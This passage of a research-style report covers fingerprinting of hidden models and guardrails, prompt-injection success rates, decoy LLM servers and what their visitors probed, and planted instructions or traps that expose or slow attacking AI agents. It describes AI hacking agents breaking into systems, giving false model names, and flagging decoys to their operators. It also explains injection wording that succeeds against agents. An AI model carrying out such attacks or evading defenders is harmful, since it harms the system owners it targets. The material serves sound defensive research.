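The harness alone can change how vulnerable a model is. *ClawSafety* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses, and attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Malicious skill files worked better than malicious emails in OpenClaw, but emails worked better in Nanobot, succeeding 62.5% of the time compared with 50.0% for skill files.

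Added defenses can matter far more. Bhatti and Vaddina compared runs of GPT-4o in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The strongest defense reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 47.7% to 6.8%. An attacker who identified the model as GPT-4o would not know which rate applied.

How well a defense works is hard to predict, even for someone who knows which one the operator uses. Alizadeh and colleagues found that repeating the user's request after each tool call stopped every attack on GPT-4o across 16 banking tasks. When they expanded the set to 48 tasks, this defense became much less effective, and no defense stopped every attack.

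Tool permissions limit what a successful injection can do. A model may follow an injected instruction to email a customer's address to a stranger, but nothing happens if the agent can't send email. In the 16-task test, restricting the agent to the tools needed for its task reduced the attack success rate to 3.1%. The model's name doesn't reveal these permissions or any system prompt instructions about how to treat outside text.

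An operator can also patch a weakness without changing the model, which leaves the fingerprint the same but makes the attacker's knowledge outdated. There is little public evidence on how often operators do this.

### Identifying the guardrail

An attacker could try to fill some of these gaps by fingerprinting the guardrail separately. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AP-Test, which looks for a guardrail's characteristic mistakes. It uses harmless questions, altered so that one particular guardrail wrongly rejects them while others let them through. A service that refuses these questions about as often as that guardrail does probably uses it. The paper's cutoff is a refusal rate at least 71% as high as the guardrail's.

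To test for a guardrail that checks the model's replies, AP-Test prompts the model to repeat the altered text, so that the text appears in the reply. This is less reliable if the model repeats the text inaccurately.

Yang and colleagues used AP-Test to look for four open guardrails, WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard, in simulated services running Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o. It classified every service correctly. It also correctly identified all 36 combinations of input and output guardrails tested with Llama 3.1. The underlying model made little difference, so attackers could identify the guardrail without first identifying the model. Just as model fingerprinting can identify related models, AP-Test identified related guardrails, finding a strong match to Llama Guard in two that Nvidia had built from it.

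These results don't cover most of what an operator might add. AP-Test needs a copy of the guardrail to find its mistakes, and the study left out rule-based filters and proprietary guardrails. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) showed that an outsider can train an imitation of a guardrail that nobody can download, using its observed decisions. This requires repeated queries to the service, so the attacker loses some of the secrecy that makes identification attractive.

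### A worked example

The value of identification depends on its accuracy and on what else the attacker could do. In an invented example, a service runs one of 27 equally likely models. The attacker has an attack tailored to each one, which succeeds 60% of the time on the right model and 10% on any other. If the attacker identifies the model correctly with probability $a$, the chance of success is

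$$0.6a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.5a.$$

The table uses the accuracies that Li and colleagues measured for LLMmap and AdaptPrint on realistic services.

| How the attacker chooses | Chance of naming the right model | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 3.7% | 11.9% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 28.3% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| One attack that works 40% of the time on every model | Not needed | 40.0% |

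The general attack beats attacks tailored to a model identified by random guess or by LLMmap, but it does not beat attacks tailored using AdaptPrint. Tailoring is better only when identification is more than 60% accurate.

The result changes if the tailored attack works more often after a wrong guess. Suppose every wrong guess is a close relative of the right model, and an attack tailored to that relative still works on the right model 30% of the time. The chance of success is then 41.0% with LLMmap and 54.2% with AdaptPrint, so even LLMmap slightly beats the general attack. For attacks that transfer within a model family, identifying the family may be enough.

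A strong filter reduces the advantage of identifying the model. If it stops nine out of ten attacks of either kind, AdaptPrint's success rate falls from 50.3% to 5.0% and the general attack's falls from 40% to 4.0%, so AdaptPrint's lead shrinks from about ten percentage points to one.

### Is hiding the name a useful defense?

Identifying the model helps an attacker most when they have few chances to test the real service, the best available attack works on only one model or model family, and the deployment is simple enough to copy. It helps little when a general attack works nearly as well or when the outcome depends mainly on filters and permissions.

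Hiding the model's name is easy but provides limited protection. In the worked example, the tailored attack would succeed 60% of the time if the operator published the name. Hiding it would reduce that to 50.3% against an attacker with AdaptPrint. An attacker with only LLMmap would do better to use the general attack, which succeeds 40% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that concealment doesn't necessarily prevent model-specific attacks.

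Operators can reasonably keep the model's name private, but they should choose and test their other defenses as if attackers knew it. Hofer and colleagues follow the same rule in their experiments, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century maxim that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

There is still no direct evidence on the full sequence of identifying a hidden model and then tailoring an attack to it. Pasquini and colleagues identified a hidden model and attacked it, but did not compare the result with an untailored attack. Bhatti and Vaddina made that comparison, but their attacker knew the model from the start and could choose only from a handful of existing templates. A proper test would fingerprint many services with different models and defenses, then try tailored and general attacks on each. It would also count the attempts, since needing fewer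 attempts on the live service may be the main benefit of knowing the model's name.

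## What have decoy model servers recorded about the people who probe them?

The laboratory studies show that an outsider can identify a hidden model, but they do not show whether real attackers try to. To find out, security companies and universities have put decoy model servers on the internet and recorded who contacts them. Most visitors want to know which model a server runs, and nearly all of them find out by reading its name from a list.

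### How a decoy model server works

People run models on their own computers with programs such as Ollama and vLLM. LiteLLM passes requests to many models through one connection. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and requires no password. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) point out in *InferD* that owners who follow Ollama's instructions for sharing a server among several users open it to all network connections. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the models.

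A decoy imitates a server left open by mistake. It reports a software version and a list of models, and logs every request with the sender's internet address. It usually has no model behind it. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy picks its replies from 40 to 60 prewritten ones and varies small details each time. They decided against a real model because it would cost money to run and visitors could abuse it. They also block all new outgoing connections, so nobody can use the decoy to attack a third party.

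Visitors can detect prewritten replies by asking questions with checkable answers, or by noticing replies that arrive faster than a model could write them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a decoy called Ollure that waits two to three seconds before answering a prompt, and almost a minute longer if the requested model is supposedly not yet in memory. One version can also do simple arithmetic and repeat a phrase on request, because visitors often asked for these.

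Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, imitated a powerful AI server with 500 saved replies from a real model. By the third week, a program called LLM-Scanner had started sending it simple abstract questions to check whether the replies were canned.

### What Vectoral's decoys recorded

Vectoral, a fraud detection company, put 14 decoys imitating Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM online in late October 2026. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, as Lenhard reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026). The first malicious request came within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 addresses were contacting the decoys each day.

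| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: model lists, version and health checks | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Searches for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on software the decoys did not imitate | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Use of the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract the system prompt | 1.8% | 32 |
| Searches for servers that give agents tools | 1.4% | 2,161 |
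| Tampering with models and settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked for generated text. (Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests to tool servers, while the table gives it as the number of addresses. The table is probably right, since 1.4% of all requests would be about 6,000.)

A few clients can account for a large share of the requests. One client sent the same multiplication prompt 6,408 times. If Lenhard counted these requests as unauthorized use, that client sent about a quarter of the requests in that category.

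Vectoral collected the data for its own fraud-detection models and has a commercial interest in showing that abuse is common. But independent decoys also received mostly inventory requests. Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, 79% of them for information about the server or its models. Hammouchi and Lenzini's server received 24,192 requests in eight weeks, 64% of them for the model list or the front page alone.

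The reports differ much more on what share of visitors try the model. At least 36% of the addresses that contacted Elzer and colleagues' decoys sent a request to generate text, six times the share for Vectoral's decoys. Vectoral's decoys imitated more products and also logged general web scanning, which may explain part of the gap.

### Reading the name and testing the model

A visitor can learn a model's name from the server's metadata by requesting its list of models. The request never reaches a model, and the list contains whatever names someone has entered. Asking the model for its name is unreliable and, like fingerprinting, requires sending prompts.

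Elzer and colleagues published detailed enough counts to separate these.

| What the visitor requested | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lists or details of models | 184,629 | 63.5% |
| Software version or front page | 46,212 | 15.9% |
| Arithmetic, or repeating or reversing text | 38,926 | 13.4% |
| Answers about the model or the system it runs on | 4,148 | 1.4% |
| Replies to other prompts | 12,761 | 4.4% |
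| Model downloads, changes and other functions | 4,211 | 1.4% |

Visitors looked up models in the metadata about 45 times as often as they asked a model about itself or its system. The difference was larger on decoys run by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group. From February to June 2026, those decoys received about 31,000 requests for model lists and 446 prompts asking the model to identify itself.

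At most 19% of the requests to Elzer and colleagues' decoys could have been behavioral fingerprinting, because only 19% contained prompts. The true share is probably far lower, since most of the prompts set tasks such as multiplying 7 by 8. The answer can show that a working model is present but reveals little about which one. Elzer and colleagues think the senders wanted to confirm access or gauge the model's abilities.

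Vectoral's visitors used harder versions of the same check. The most common was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep all run away except 20, with different numbers each time so that a stored answer would fail. Another prompt asked the model to reverse the code "b4k", add 3 to the digit and capitalize the letters. A decoy with prewritten replies would almost certainly miss the right answer, "K7B", and a weak model might too.

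Neither Lenhard nor Elzer and colleagues describe anyone using a set of questions like LLMmap's. They might have missed it, because some useful questions look ordinary and the visitor would compare the replies with those of known models away from the decoy server.

The closest thing to systematic fingerprinting appears in a January 2026 report by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. Starting on December 28, 2025, two addresses tried at least 73 "model endpoints", which here seems to mean models named in the requests rather than separate servers. They covered all the major families, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days. GreyNoise lists these test prompts:

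| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| How many states are there in the United States? | 27,778 |
| The same question, plus today's date and "What model are you?" | 17,979 |
| An empty prompt | 8,073 |
| How many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

GreyNoise believes the sender chose harmless prompts to avoid setting off alarms while finding out which models responded. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for the model's name. The question about the date could also help identify a model, because a model without access to a clock may guess a date close to the end of its training data.

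Visitors have little reason to infer a model's name when the server reports it, but the reported name can be false. A decoy with no model behind it reports only false names. On a real open Ollama server, anyone can create a model under any name, so an earlier intruder may have changed the name. Elzer and colleagues recorded 29 attempts to give a new model the name of an existing official one. Lenhard also saw attempts to replace the model being served, which could let an intruder send harmful commands to any agent that relies on the server.

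These decoys reveal little about how attackers approach a chatbot whose model is hidden, because they all display a model name to anyone who asks.

### Why people look for open models

One motive is free computing power. The security company Sysdig points out that an open server comes with no usage limit or bill. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) found the same question about states in the logs of another honeypot and concluded that the senders wanted models to use, not necessarily to exploit. Visitors to the Raspberry Pi asked it to process technical documentation for a microprocessor and to write an erotic novel. In a separate report, Zenity Labs describes three operators who tried to use its decoys as the model behind their own hacking tools.

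Others want access they can resell. HackingPassion, a security blog, describes a marketplace that uses hijacked servers to sell access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below normal prices. A decoy can end up in such a supply chain. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 someone found a decoy, relabeled it with the names of sought-after models and added it to directories of free AI services. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that the decoy then received a real coding agent's session, including its conversation history and the output of commands that list or read files. The programmer presumably didn't know where the requests were going.

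Elzer and colleagues also recorded 172 system prompts, all telling the model to pretend to be kimi-k2.7-code or glm-5.2, two more capable models. They class this as role-playing, but a reseller might do the same to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

Some prompts look like attempts to catch this kind of substitution. One of Vectoral's visitors asked for the name of the underlying model and added, "Do not repeat the alias I supplied." The sender had apparently requested a model by one name and suspected that the server was running another. It could have been a reseller checking its supply or a buyer checking a reseller. The multiplication prompt sent 6,408 times was a weaker check, because it included the answer to 17 times 19 and a model only had to copy it. The required reply began with "ROUTER_OK", which suggests that a program was checking whether the server still worked before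 sending it other people's requests.

Many attackers don't care about the model. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received 601 requests from three addresses containing a program that searches a server for passwords and keys to cloud services, which would work equally well whichever model the server ran. Decoys run by the security company Wiz also recorded credential theft, as well as cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

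Researchers also scan the internet, and their requests can look much like an attacker's. GreyNoise concluded that one campaign, which tried to make servers connect to an outside address, was probably run by security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. The campaign used a standard security-testing service to confirm which attempts worked. GreyNoise attributed the campaign that probed the 73 endpoints to a "professional threat actor", because its two addresses had been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws. That is reasonable evidence, but hosting companies can reassign addresses, so someone else may have made the earlier attempts.

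Zenity Labs also suspects a malicious campaign. Its stronger evidence is that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. It also cites the number of requests, but that is weak evidence because research scanners send many too.

### What a honeynet cannot show

A single request rarely reveals its sender's intent. Stevens interpreted the question about states as a search for free models, while GreyNoise interpreted it as preparation for attacks. Both interpretations could be right, even for the same sender. On Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, 71% of the addresses sent only one request, so there was no later behavior to help explain it.

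Neither the number of sessions nor the number of addresses shows how many people probed a decoy server. Two addresses produced 88% of the sessions GreyNoise recorded over about three months. In the campaign that GreyNoise attributed to researchers, 62 addresses in 27 countries shared nearly identical software signatures, so a single person or group could have controlled them all. Many people can also appear as one address when a reseller forwards its customers' requests.

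Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded two versions of a password-stealing program. The first came from a mobile network in Tunisia, and an expanded version came three days later from a hosting company in Germany. Both senders' software identified itself with the same unusual label, which suggests that the senders used the same tool, but Hammouchi and Lenzini do not conclude that they were the same person.

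A decoy's design also affects how much traffic it gets. Ollure had two versions, a simple one that gave every prompt the same reply and one that could answer basic questions. About 1,800 addresses contacted each version, but the simple one received 203,303 requests and the other 87,584. Elzer and colleagues link the higher number of requests to automated retries and repeated probing. So more requests don't necessarily mean that more people are interested.

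Careful attackers may be missing from the logs. They can find servers through a public search engine such as Shodan without contacting them, and they can leave as soon as they recognize a decoy. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded no use of their planted passwords and no long sessions by AI agents. They attribute this partly to the short trial and to not having spread the passwords where thieves would find them, but also to how easily a capable agent could detect the decoy.

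Decoys also can't show how often intruders reach real servers. On November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%), according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 3,091 servers, the signs included models with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", which someone had apparently left as markers. The scan would have missed visitors who only read the list or used a model that was already there, since neither changes the list. It may also have included some decoys.

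Some honeypot operators have started planting bait to make visitors reveal themselves. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, calls ordinary background traffic "increasingly of little value" and now plants fake cloud passwords as honeytokens. Others plant instructions designed to make an attacking AI agent expose itself.

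## Can planted instructions expose an attacking AI agent?

A script that tries stolen passwords on thousands of servers looks for a few expected replies and ignores any other text. A person who breaks in can read that text, but takes several seconds to react and has little reason to do what it suggests. An AI agent passes the text to its language model, which chooses the next command, so the agent may almost immediately obey a sentence written for the model. Defenders exploit this difference by planting decoy instructions that reveal something about an agent whether it obeys or refuses.

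Planted instructions caught a few suspected agents in late 2024 and derailed most attacks in laboratory tests that year. Newer models recognize at least the best-known wording and often conclude from it that the machine is a trap. A request that looks like an ordinary part of the service now works much better.

### A honeypot for AI agents

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted Cowrie, a honeypot that imitates a server accepting logins over SSH, the standard way to control a computer remotely. They planted instructions in the login banner, files and the output of common commands. For example, a visitor who requested the system's version also received a note about a secret command, "cat8193", which had to include the name of the first US president. A visitor who typed "cat8193 /Washington" had followed an English sentence and supplied a fact that no password-guessing script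 would contain. The honeypot then displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals, which might reveal the agent's instructions.

Reworr and Volkov's honeypot starts with a harmless request and asks for the visitor's system prompt only if the visitor complies. They chose this order after testing decoy instructions on their own GPT-4o agents. An "important message" that claimed to come from the agent's user worked better than an order to ignore previous instructions, but it worked less well when it asked for the system prompt.

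They also measured response times. Their own agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a quick response rules out a person but not a script. Obeying the instruction rules out a script, but a person could also do it. The project calls a visitor that obeys a "potential" agent, and a "confirmed" one if it is also fast.

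The honeypot ran on ten addresses in various countries, with enticing domain names such as gov-defense-dev.il. According to the project's January 2025 report, it recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight potential agents in about three months, or about one potential agent per million attempts.

Some of the eight may have been people. In one session, the visitor obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a human who happened to comply. In another, the visitor's median response time was 1.7 seconds, but it never revealed its instructions.

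The honeypot could also have missed many agents, because any that ignored the instructions would have looked like scripts. If one agent in ten obeyed, eight detections would mean about 80 agents had visited. The count therefore can't show how common AI attackers were, and a later rise or fall could reflect a change in how often models obey.

The time limit may be too short for current agents. *Say Shibboleth* includes the log of an attack in which Kimi-K3 took about five to nine seconds for each of four consecutive requests. A 1.7-second limit would have classed it as a person, although it had to write a paragraph each time and would presumably have sent a short command faster.

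### Planted text that disrupts an attack

Two other studies from 2024 tested whether planted text could stop an attack as well as detect it. In the Cambridge dissertation *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) ran attacking agents based on Llama 3 405B, Mistral Large 2 or GPT-4o on a network with a decoy and a vulnerable machine to be protected. When an agent scanned the decoy with Nmap, the results included the planted text.

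Heckel tried three kinds of text: a statement that the agent's actions were wrong and illegal, a command for the agent to run, and an offer of a fake hacking tool. Heckel tested each text on each model three times without a warning and three times after a warning that the scan results might contain a prompt injection.

| Planted text | Successes without a warning | Successes with a warning |
|---|---|---|
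| Appeal to stop | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Command to run | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fake hacking tool | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Heckel scored one attempt as half a success. The appeals failed because the agents noticed the odd text and moved on to another service. The warning protected GPT-4o from the command in all three trials, but GPT-4o still accepted the fake tool every time. Llama sometimes escaped because it used up its steps examining the tool. Three trials per model are too few to measure success rates precisely, but text that helped the agent toward its goal clearly worked better than text that opposed it.

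Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used the same principle in a system called Mantis. Mantis runs decoys that look easy to attack, such as a file server that needs no password, alongside a real service. Mantis sends its injection only after a visitor has broken into a decoy, which is good reason to treat the visitor as hostile. The researchers also found agents easier to manipulate once they had made some progress, so the injection is worded as congratulations on having almost succeeded, with the defender's instruction presented as the last step. Formatting codes hide the text from people who view the reply on a screen.

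Mantis can trap the agent in a "tarpit", a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders, with tempting names such as "db_backups". In the tests, agents that entered it kept opening deeper folders without turning back. The defender can also put thousands of folders at each level, so that the agent's model has to process very long lists. This costs the attacker money if the model runs on a commercial API, which charges for every token. The amount depends on the harness. PentestGPT, which resends recent results with each request, was more expensive to run in the tarpit than a harness that summarized or truncated them.

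Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three harnesses running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy targets, which made the defender's task harder because an agent might find the real weakness before trying the decoy. Without Mantis, the agents took over the target in 60% to 100% of runs. With Mantis, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and the defense worked in about 95%. Most of the defense's failures came when an agent couldn't break into the decoy and switched to another service, so it never received the injection.

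Mantis uses general wording in its injections because the defender does not know which model is attacking. Pasquini and colleagues suggest identifying the model with LLMmap and then tailoring the injection to it, but they did not test this. It would be difficult because the defender of a server usually can't query the attacker's model.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, proposed similar defenses, including loops to trap agents and honeytokens to expose language models.

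### Striking back

Some decoys, including ones in both 2024 studies, get the agent to run the defender's code on the computer the attacker is using. Many countries' laws against unauthorized access make no exception for victims of an attack, and the attacker may have hijacked the computer from an innocent person. A defender could argue that the attacker's own agent ran the code, but that would not help an innocent owner. Heckel envisages leaving this step to the authorities, and also suggests researching text that makes the agent produce gibberish or badly formatted commands, which would disrupt the attack without running code on anyone else's machine.

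### An injection compared with an ordinary request

The 2024 results came from models that were easier to manipulate, and developers have since trained models to resist injections. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues compared an injection with a request built into the service itself. Their decoy offered passwords and keys that an attacker would want, and it used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

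In one version, the decoy opened a connection only after the visitor named its model. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server send requests back to the visitor's model, so a question about that model looks plausible. The decoy required the feature. Its error message did not mention AI agents or tell the visitor to abandon its task.

Two other versions had no such requirement. They contained an injection that claimed to come from the user and asked the agent to send the name of its model and harness to a particular address. The rest of the injection's wording came from a published attack in AgentDojo and closely resembles the "important message" that worked best on Reworr and Volkov's GPT-4o agents. One of the two versions addressed the agent as Mixtral, a model that none of the attackers was using. A fourth version had neither the requirement nor the injection.

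Five models attacked each version three times. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code, and two GLM and two DeepSeek models ran in Hermes Agent. The built-in request obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injections obtained it in none of 30.

The agents responded to the injections by sending 27 messages to the address, but these were empty or contained a placeholder such as "test-model" or the false name Mixtral. An ordinary script would have no reason to send anything there, so even these messages are evidence of an AI agent. A decoy instruction can therefore show that an agent is present without revealing which model it runs.

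The comparison is limited because Pasquini and colleagues were testing their own method and used one well-known injection without trying to improve it. Zero successes in 30 independent runs would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, and these runs were not fully independent because they reused the same five models. A less familiar injection might do better. Pasquini and colleagues expect that improving an injection would make it much like their built-in request, and they acknowledge that the boundary between the two is unclear.

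An attacker can still tell an agent to give a false name, in which case the defender has to rely on other evidence.

### How a failed instruction reveals the decoy

Pasquini and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and questioned them after each attack. They left out 20 of the 60 runs because the agents had looked up the machine's network name, which contained the word "trap". In the 21 remaining injection runs, every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection during the attack. Twelve then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it.

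An agent can reasonably draw this conclusion, because there is no reason for a real company server to contain a message for an AI model that claims to come from the model's user. An agent that doesn't obey the message still learns from it that somebody expected an AI visitor and tried to manipulate it. A fake password is safer for the defender because it looks like a real one, so an agent that doesn't use it may never learn that the machine was a decoy.

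The agents in the experiment kept attacking after they recognized the injection, but they reported it to their operators. One described the address as "worth flagging in the report as an intentional trap on this target". An operator who reads such a report can avoid the machine or warn others. If each agent independently has a 12 in 21 chance of calling the decoy a trap, the chance that three in a row would attack it without doing so is about 8%.

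By contrast, no agent treated the built-in request as hostile during the attack, although two of nine mentioned it afterward when asked whether the machine was a decoy. A defender can therefore keep using the request for longer, which matters for comparing attacks over months.

The agents' suspicion also makes experiments harder to interpret. An agent that has spotted a decoy might behave differently from one that believes it is attacking a real company, and the defender usually can't read the agent's reasoning to tell which is the case.

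### Decoys that waste an attacker's time

An agent's suspicion makes attacks harder to study, but it can help a defender who only wants to stop them. OpenAI recommended honeytokens at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, according to a newsletter by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. An agent that finds a password can't be sure whether using it will give access or set off an alarm, and OpenAI said this uncertainty slows attackers down.

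Tracebit calls its traps for AI agents "Context Bombs". In July, *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) introduced the first ones, short texts that trigger a model's safety training so that it refuses to continue. Heckel had doubted this approach because attackers can remove the refusals from a downloadable model. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a text that stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and a version with its refusals removed. In 82 attacks, versions without refusals gained administrator access 2.3% of the time and the original 20.5%, so removing the refusals seems to have made the model a worse attacker.

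Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports a larger test of nine techniques against seven models. Each agent began with a low-privilege account in a simulated company on Amazon's cloud and had two hours to find and exploit weaknesses. It could reach nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. Tracebit tested each technique separately and all nine together, running each model about ten times in each setup.

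One technique gives the agent encrypted files that take considerable effort to crack, and another sends it to a slow service that makes it wait and retry. A third uses a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys. A fourth, called "grandstanding", is meant to persuade the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

The comparison runs already contained ordinary decoys, such as honeytokens. The table shows how many runs reached at least one objective.

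| Attacking model | Ordinary decoys only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek combined | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GLM | All | 2 of 10 |
| Opus | All | 3 of 10 |
| Astra | All | 8 of 10 |
| All seven | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |

The average number of objectives completed per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. For the six models with complete cost records, the attacker's model spending per completed objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. Most of this 23-fold increase came from the drop in completed objectives, since the cost of a run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model.

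Even $31 is very little for access to a company's data. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once. If each attempt with Opus had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But each attempt could also set off an alarm, so delaying the attacker may help the defender more than raising the attacker's costs. With ordinary decoys, 41 of 71 runs reached an objective within five minutes, compared with none of 70 runs with all nine techniques.

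Slowing an agent down doesn't necessarily stop it. The encrypted files raised GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs. An agent also doesn't always leave a trap it has identified. One GLM run went through 825 pages made up of the same six fragments, even though the model identified the supply as effectively endless.

Tracebit is building these techniques into its products and describes itself as "naturally biased". It used comparison runs and published the failures, but the results come from one simulated environment that it designed. It excluded runs in which the model refused the task or the model's provider blocked it, so those runs did not count as successes for the traps. The published measures do not cover how often a fake security report might mislead the company's own staff or AI agents.

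The average across seven models is also a poor guide to how well a determined attacker would do, since they would choose the model that performs best. With all nine techniques in place, Astra took 81 minutes per run instead of 9 and cost $21.77 instead of $5.55, but it still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive and expects developers to include its research in future training data.

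The best trap also varies by model. The fake security report alone cut successful runs from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, but Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it. A defender who could identify the attacking model would know when to leave the report out.

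## Can a defender tell which model and harness are behind an attack?

To match traps to the attacking model, a defender has to identify it first. This is harder than identifying the model behind a chatbot because the defender can't question the attacking model. The defender sees only the requests that reach the server and, after a successful break-in, the commands the agent runs there.

Much of what reaches the server reveals little about the model. When an agent scans a machine with Nmap, for example, Nmap determines almost everything about the packets, and the model chooses only the options.

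### Recognizing a model by its commands

Shell commands can reveal more, because the model writes them itself. Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) built Trace, which identifies the model family behind a hacking agent from the commands it runs on a honeypot. *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, reports that Trace identified the right family in 98% of sessions. Random guessing among its seven models would be right 14% of the time.

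This was an easy version of the problem. Ediga and Chattopadhyay used one model from each family, so they didn't test whether Trace can distinguish models within a family. All the sessions came from a single hacking exercise. A classifier can do well by learning how each model solves that exercise, and it may do much worse when an attacker has a different goal. Trace also isn't designed to identify the harness.

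### Decoys that require writing

Pasquini and colleagues don't wait for an agent to do something distinctive. Their decoys require it to write something before it gets what it wants. They call each point where a visitor has to supply something a "gate", and they define how well a gate $g$ separates attackers as

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\big].$$

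Here $A_c$ is an agent with a particular model and harness, and $g(A_c)$ is the distribution of what it supplies at the gate. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The formula averages this distance over pairs of different agents.

Suppose one agent tries the username "admin" 80% of the time and "root" 20%, while another tries each half the time. The distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3) = 0.3$. If the two agents are equally likely, a defender who sees one login can identify the agent correctly at most $(1+0.3)/2$, or 65%, of the time. At a distance of 1, a single login would always be enough to identify the agent. A paragraph of free text usually separates models better than a username, because the model makes many more choices in writing it.

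The system built on this idea is called Shibboleth, after a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of that word gave them away. Its main decoy is the MCP server from the comparison with prompt injections. It appears to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations, and an agent has to get through three stages to obtain them:

1. The agent names its model to open a connection. The decoy refuses names in the wrong format, placeholders such as "test-model", and names that agents often borrow from other models.
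2. The agent requests the keys for one site. The decoy responds with requests for an operator-log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change, one at a time. It rejects very short texts.
3. The decoy releases fake keys after it accepts the last text.

Companies often require records like these before a change to an important system, so the requests don't look out of place. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents almost always copy an example model name if the decoy gives one, so the decoy should only describe the format of a valid name.

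They built two similar decoys. One is a change-approval desk that uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, and requires a model name and written plans. The other is an SSH server that requires the names of the model and harness but no prose.

### One recorded attack

A log of Kimi-K3 attacking from the OpenClaw harness shows how much text a decoy can collect in a minute. The log comes from an earlier version of the MCP decoy, which required five texts.

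The agent's first attempt to connect failed for a technical reason. It connected on its next attempt, eight seconds into the attack, and gave its model as "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k3". It asked for the keys to a site called Blencogo and wrote the log entry that the decoy requested. The decoy then rejected the agent's one-line description of the change as too short, and the agent sent a longer version five seconds later.

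Third, the decoy asked for a list of the checks made before the change. It always refuses the first answer to this request, whatever the answer contains, so that the defender gets a second sample. Kimi-K3 wrote a new paragraph about different checks, all presumably invented. The decoy then received a notice to the control room and a note on undoing the change, and released the fake keys 62 seconds after the agent's first request. By then the defender had a model name and seven pieces of writing.

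The agent then asked for a second site's keys and reused its earlier texts with the site's name changed. A long session therefore doesn't always provide much new evidence.

### From the log to a model's name

In that run the agent gave its real name at once, but many agents give several names. Across the three decoys, 80% of runs included more than one declaration and 32% included at least one false name. Placeholders were the most common kind of false name, followed by the names of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models in the study identified themselves at least once as a 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

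Pasquini and colleagues take the first valid name the model gives. A name is valid if it has the right format, belongs to a language model and is not on a list of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. They compiled this list before the evaluation. In one run, Claude-Sonnet-5 first gave six names of older Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all on the list. Its seventh name, "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-20250929", was valid, and its eighth was another old Claude model.

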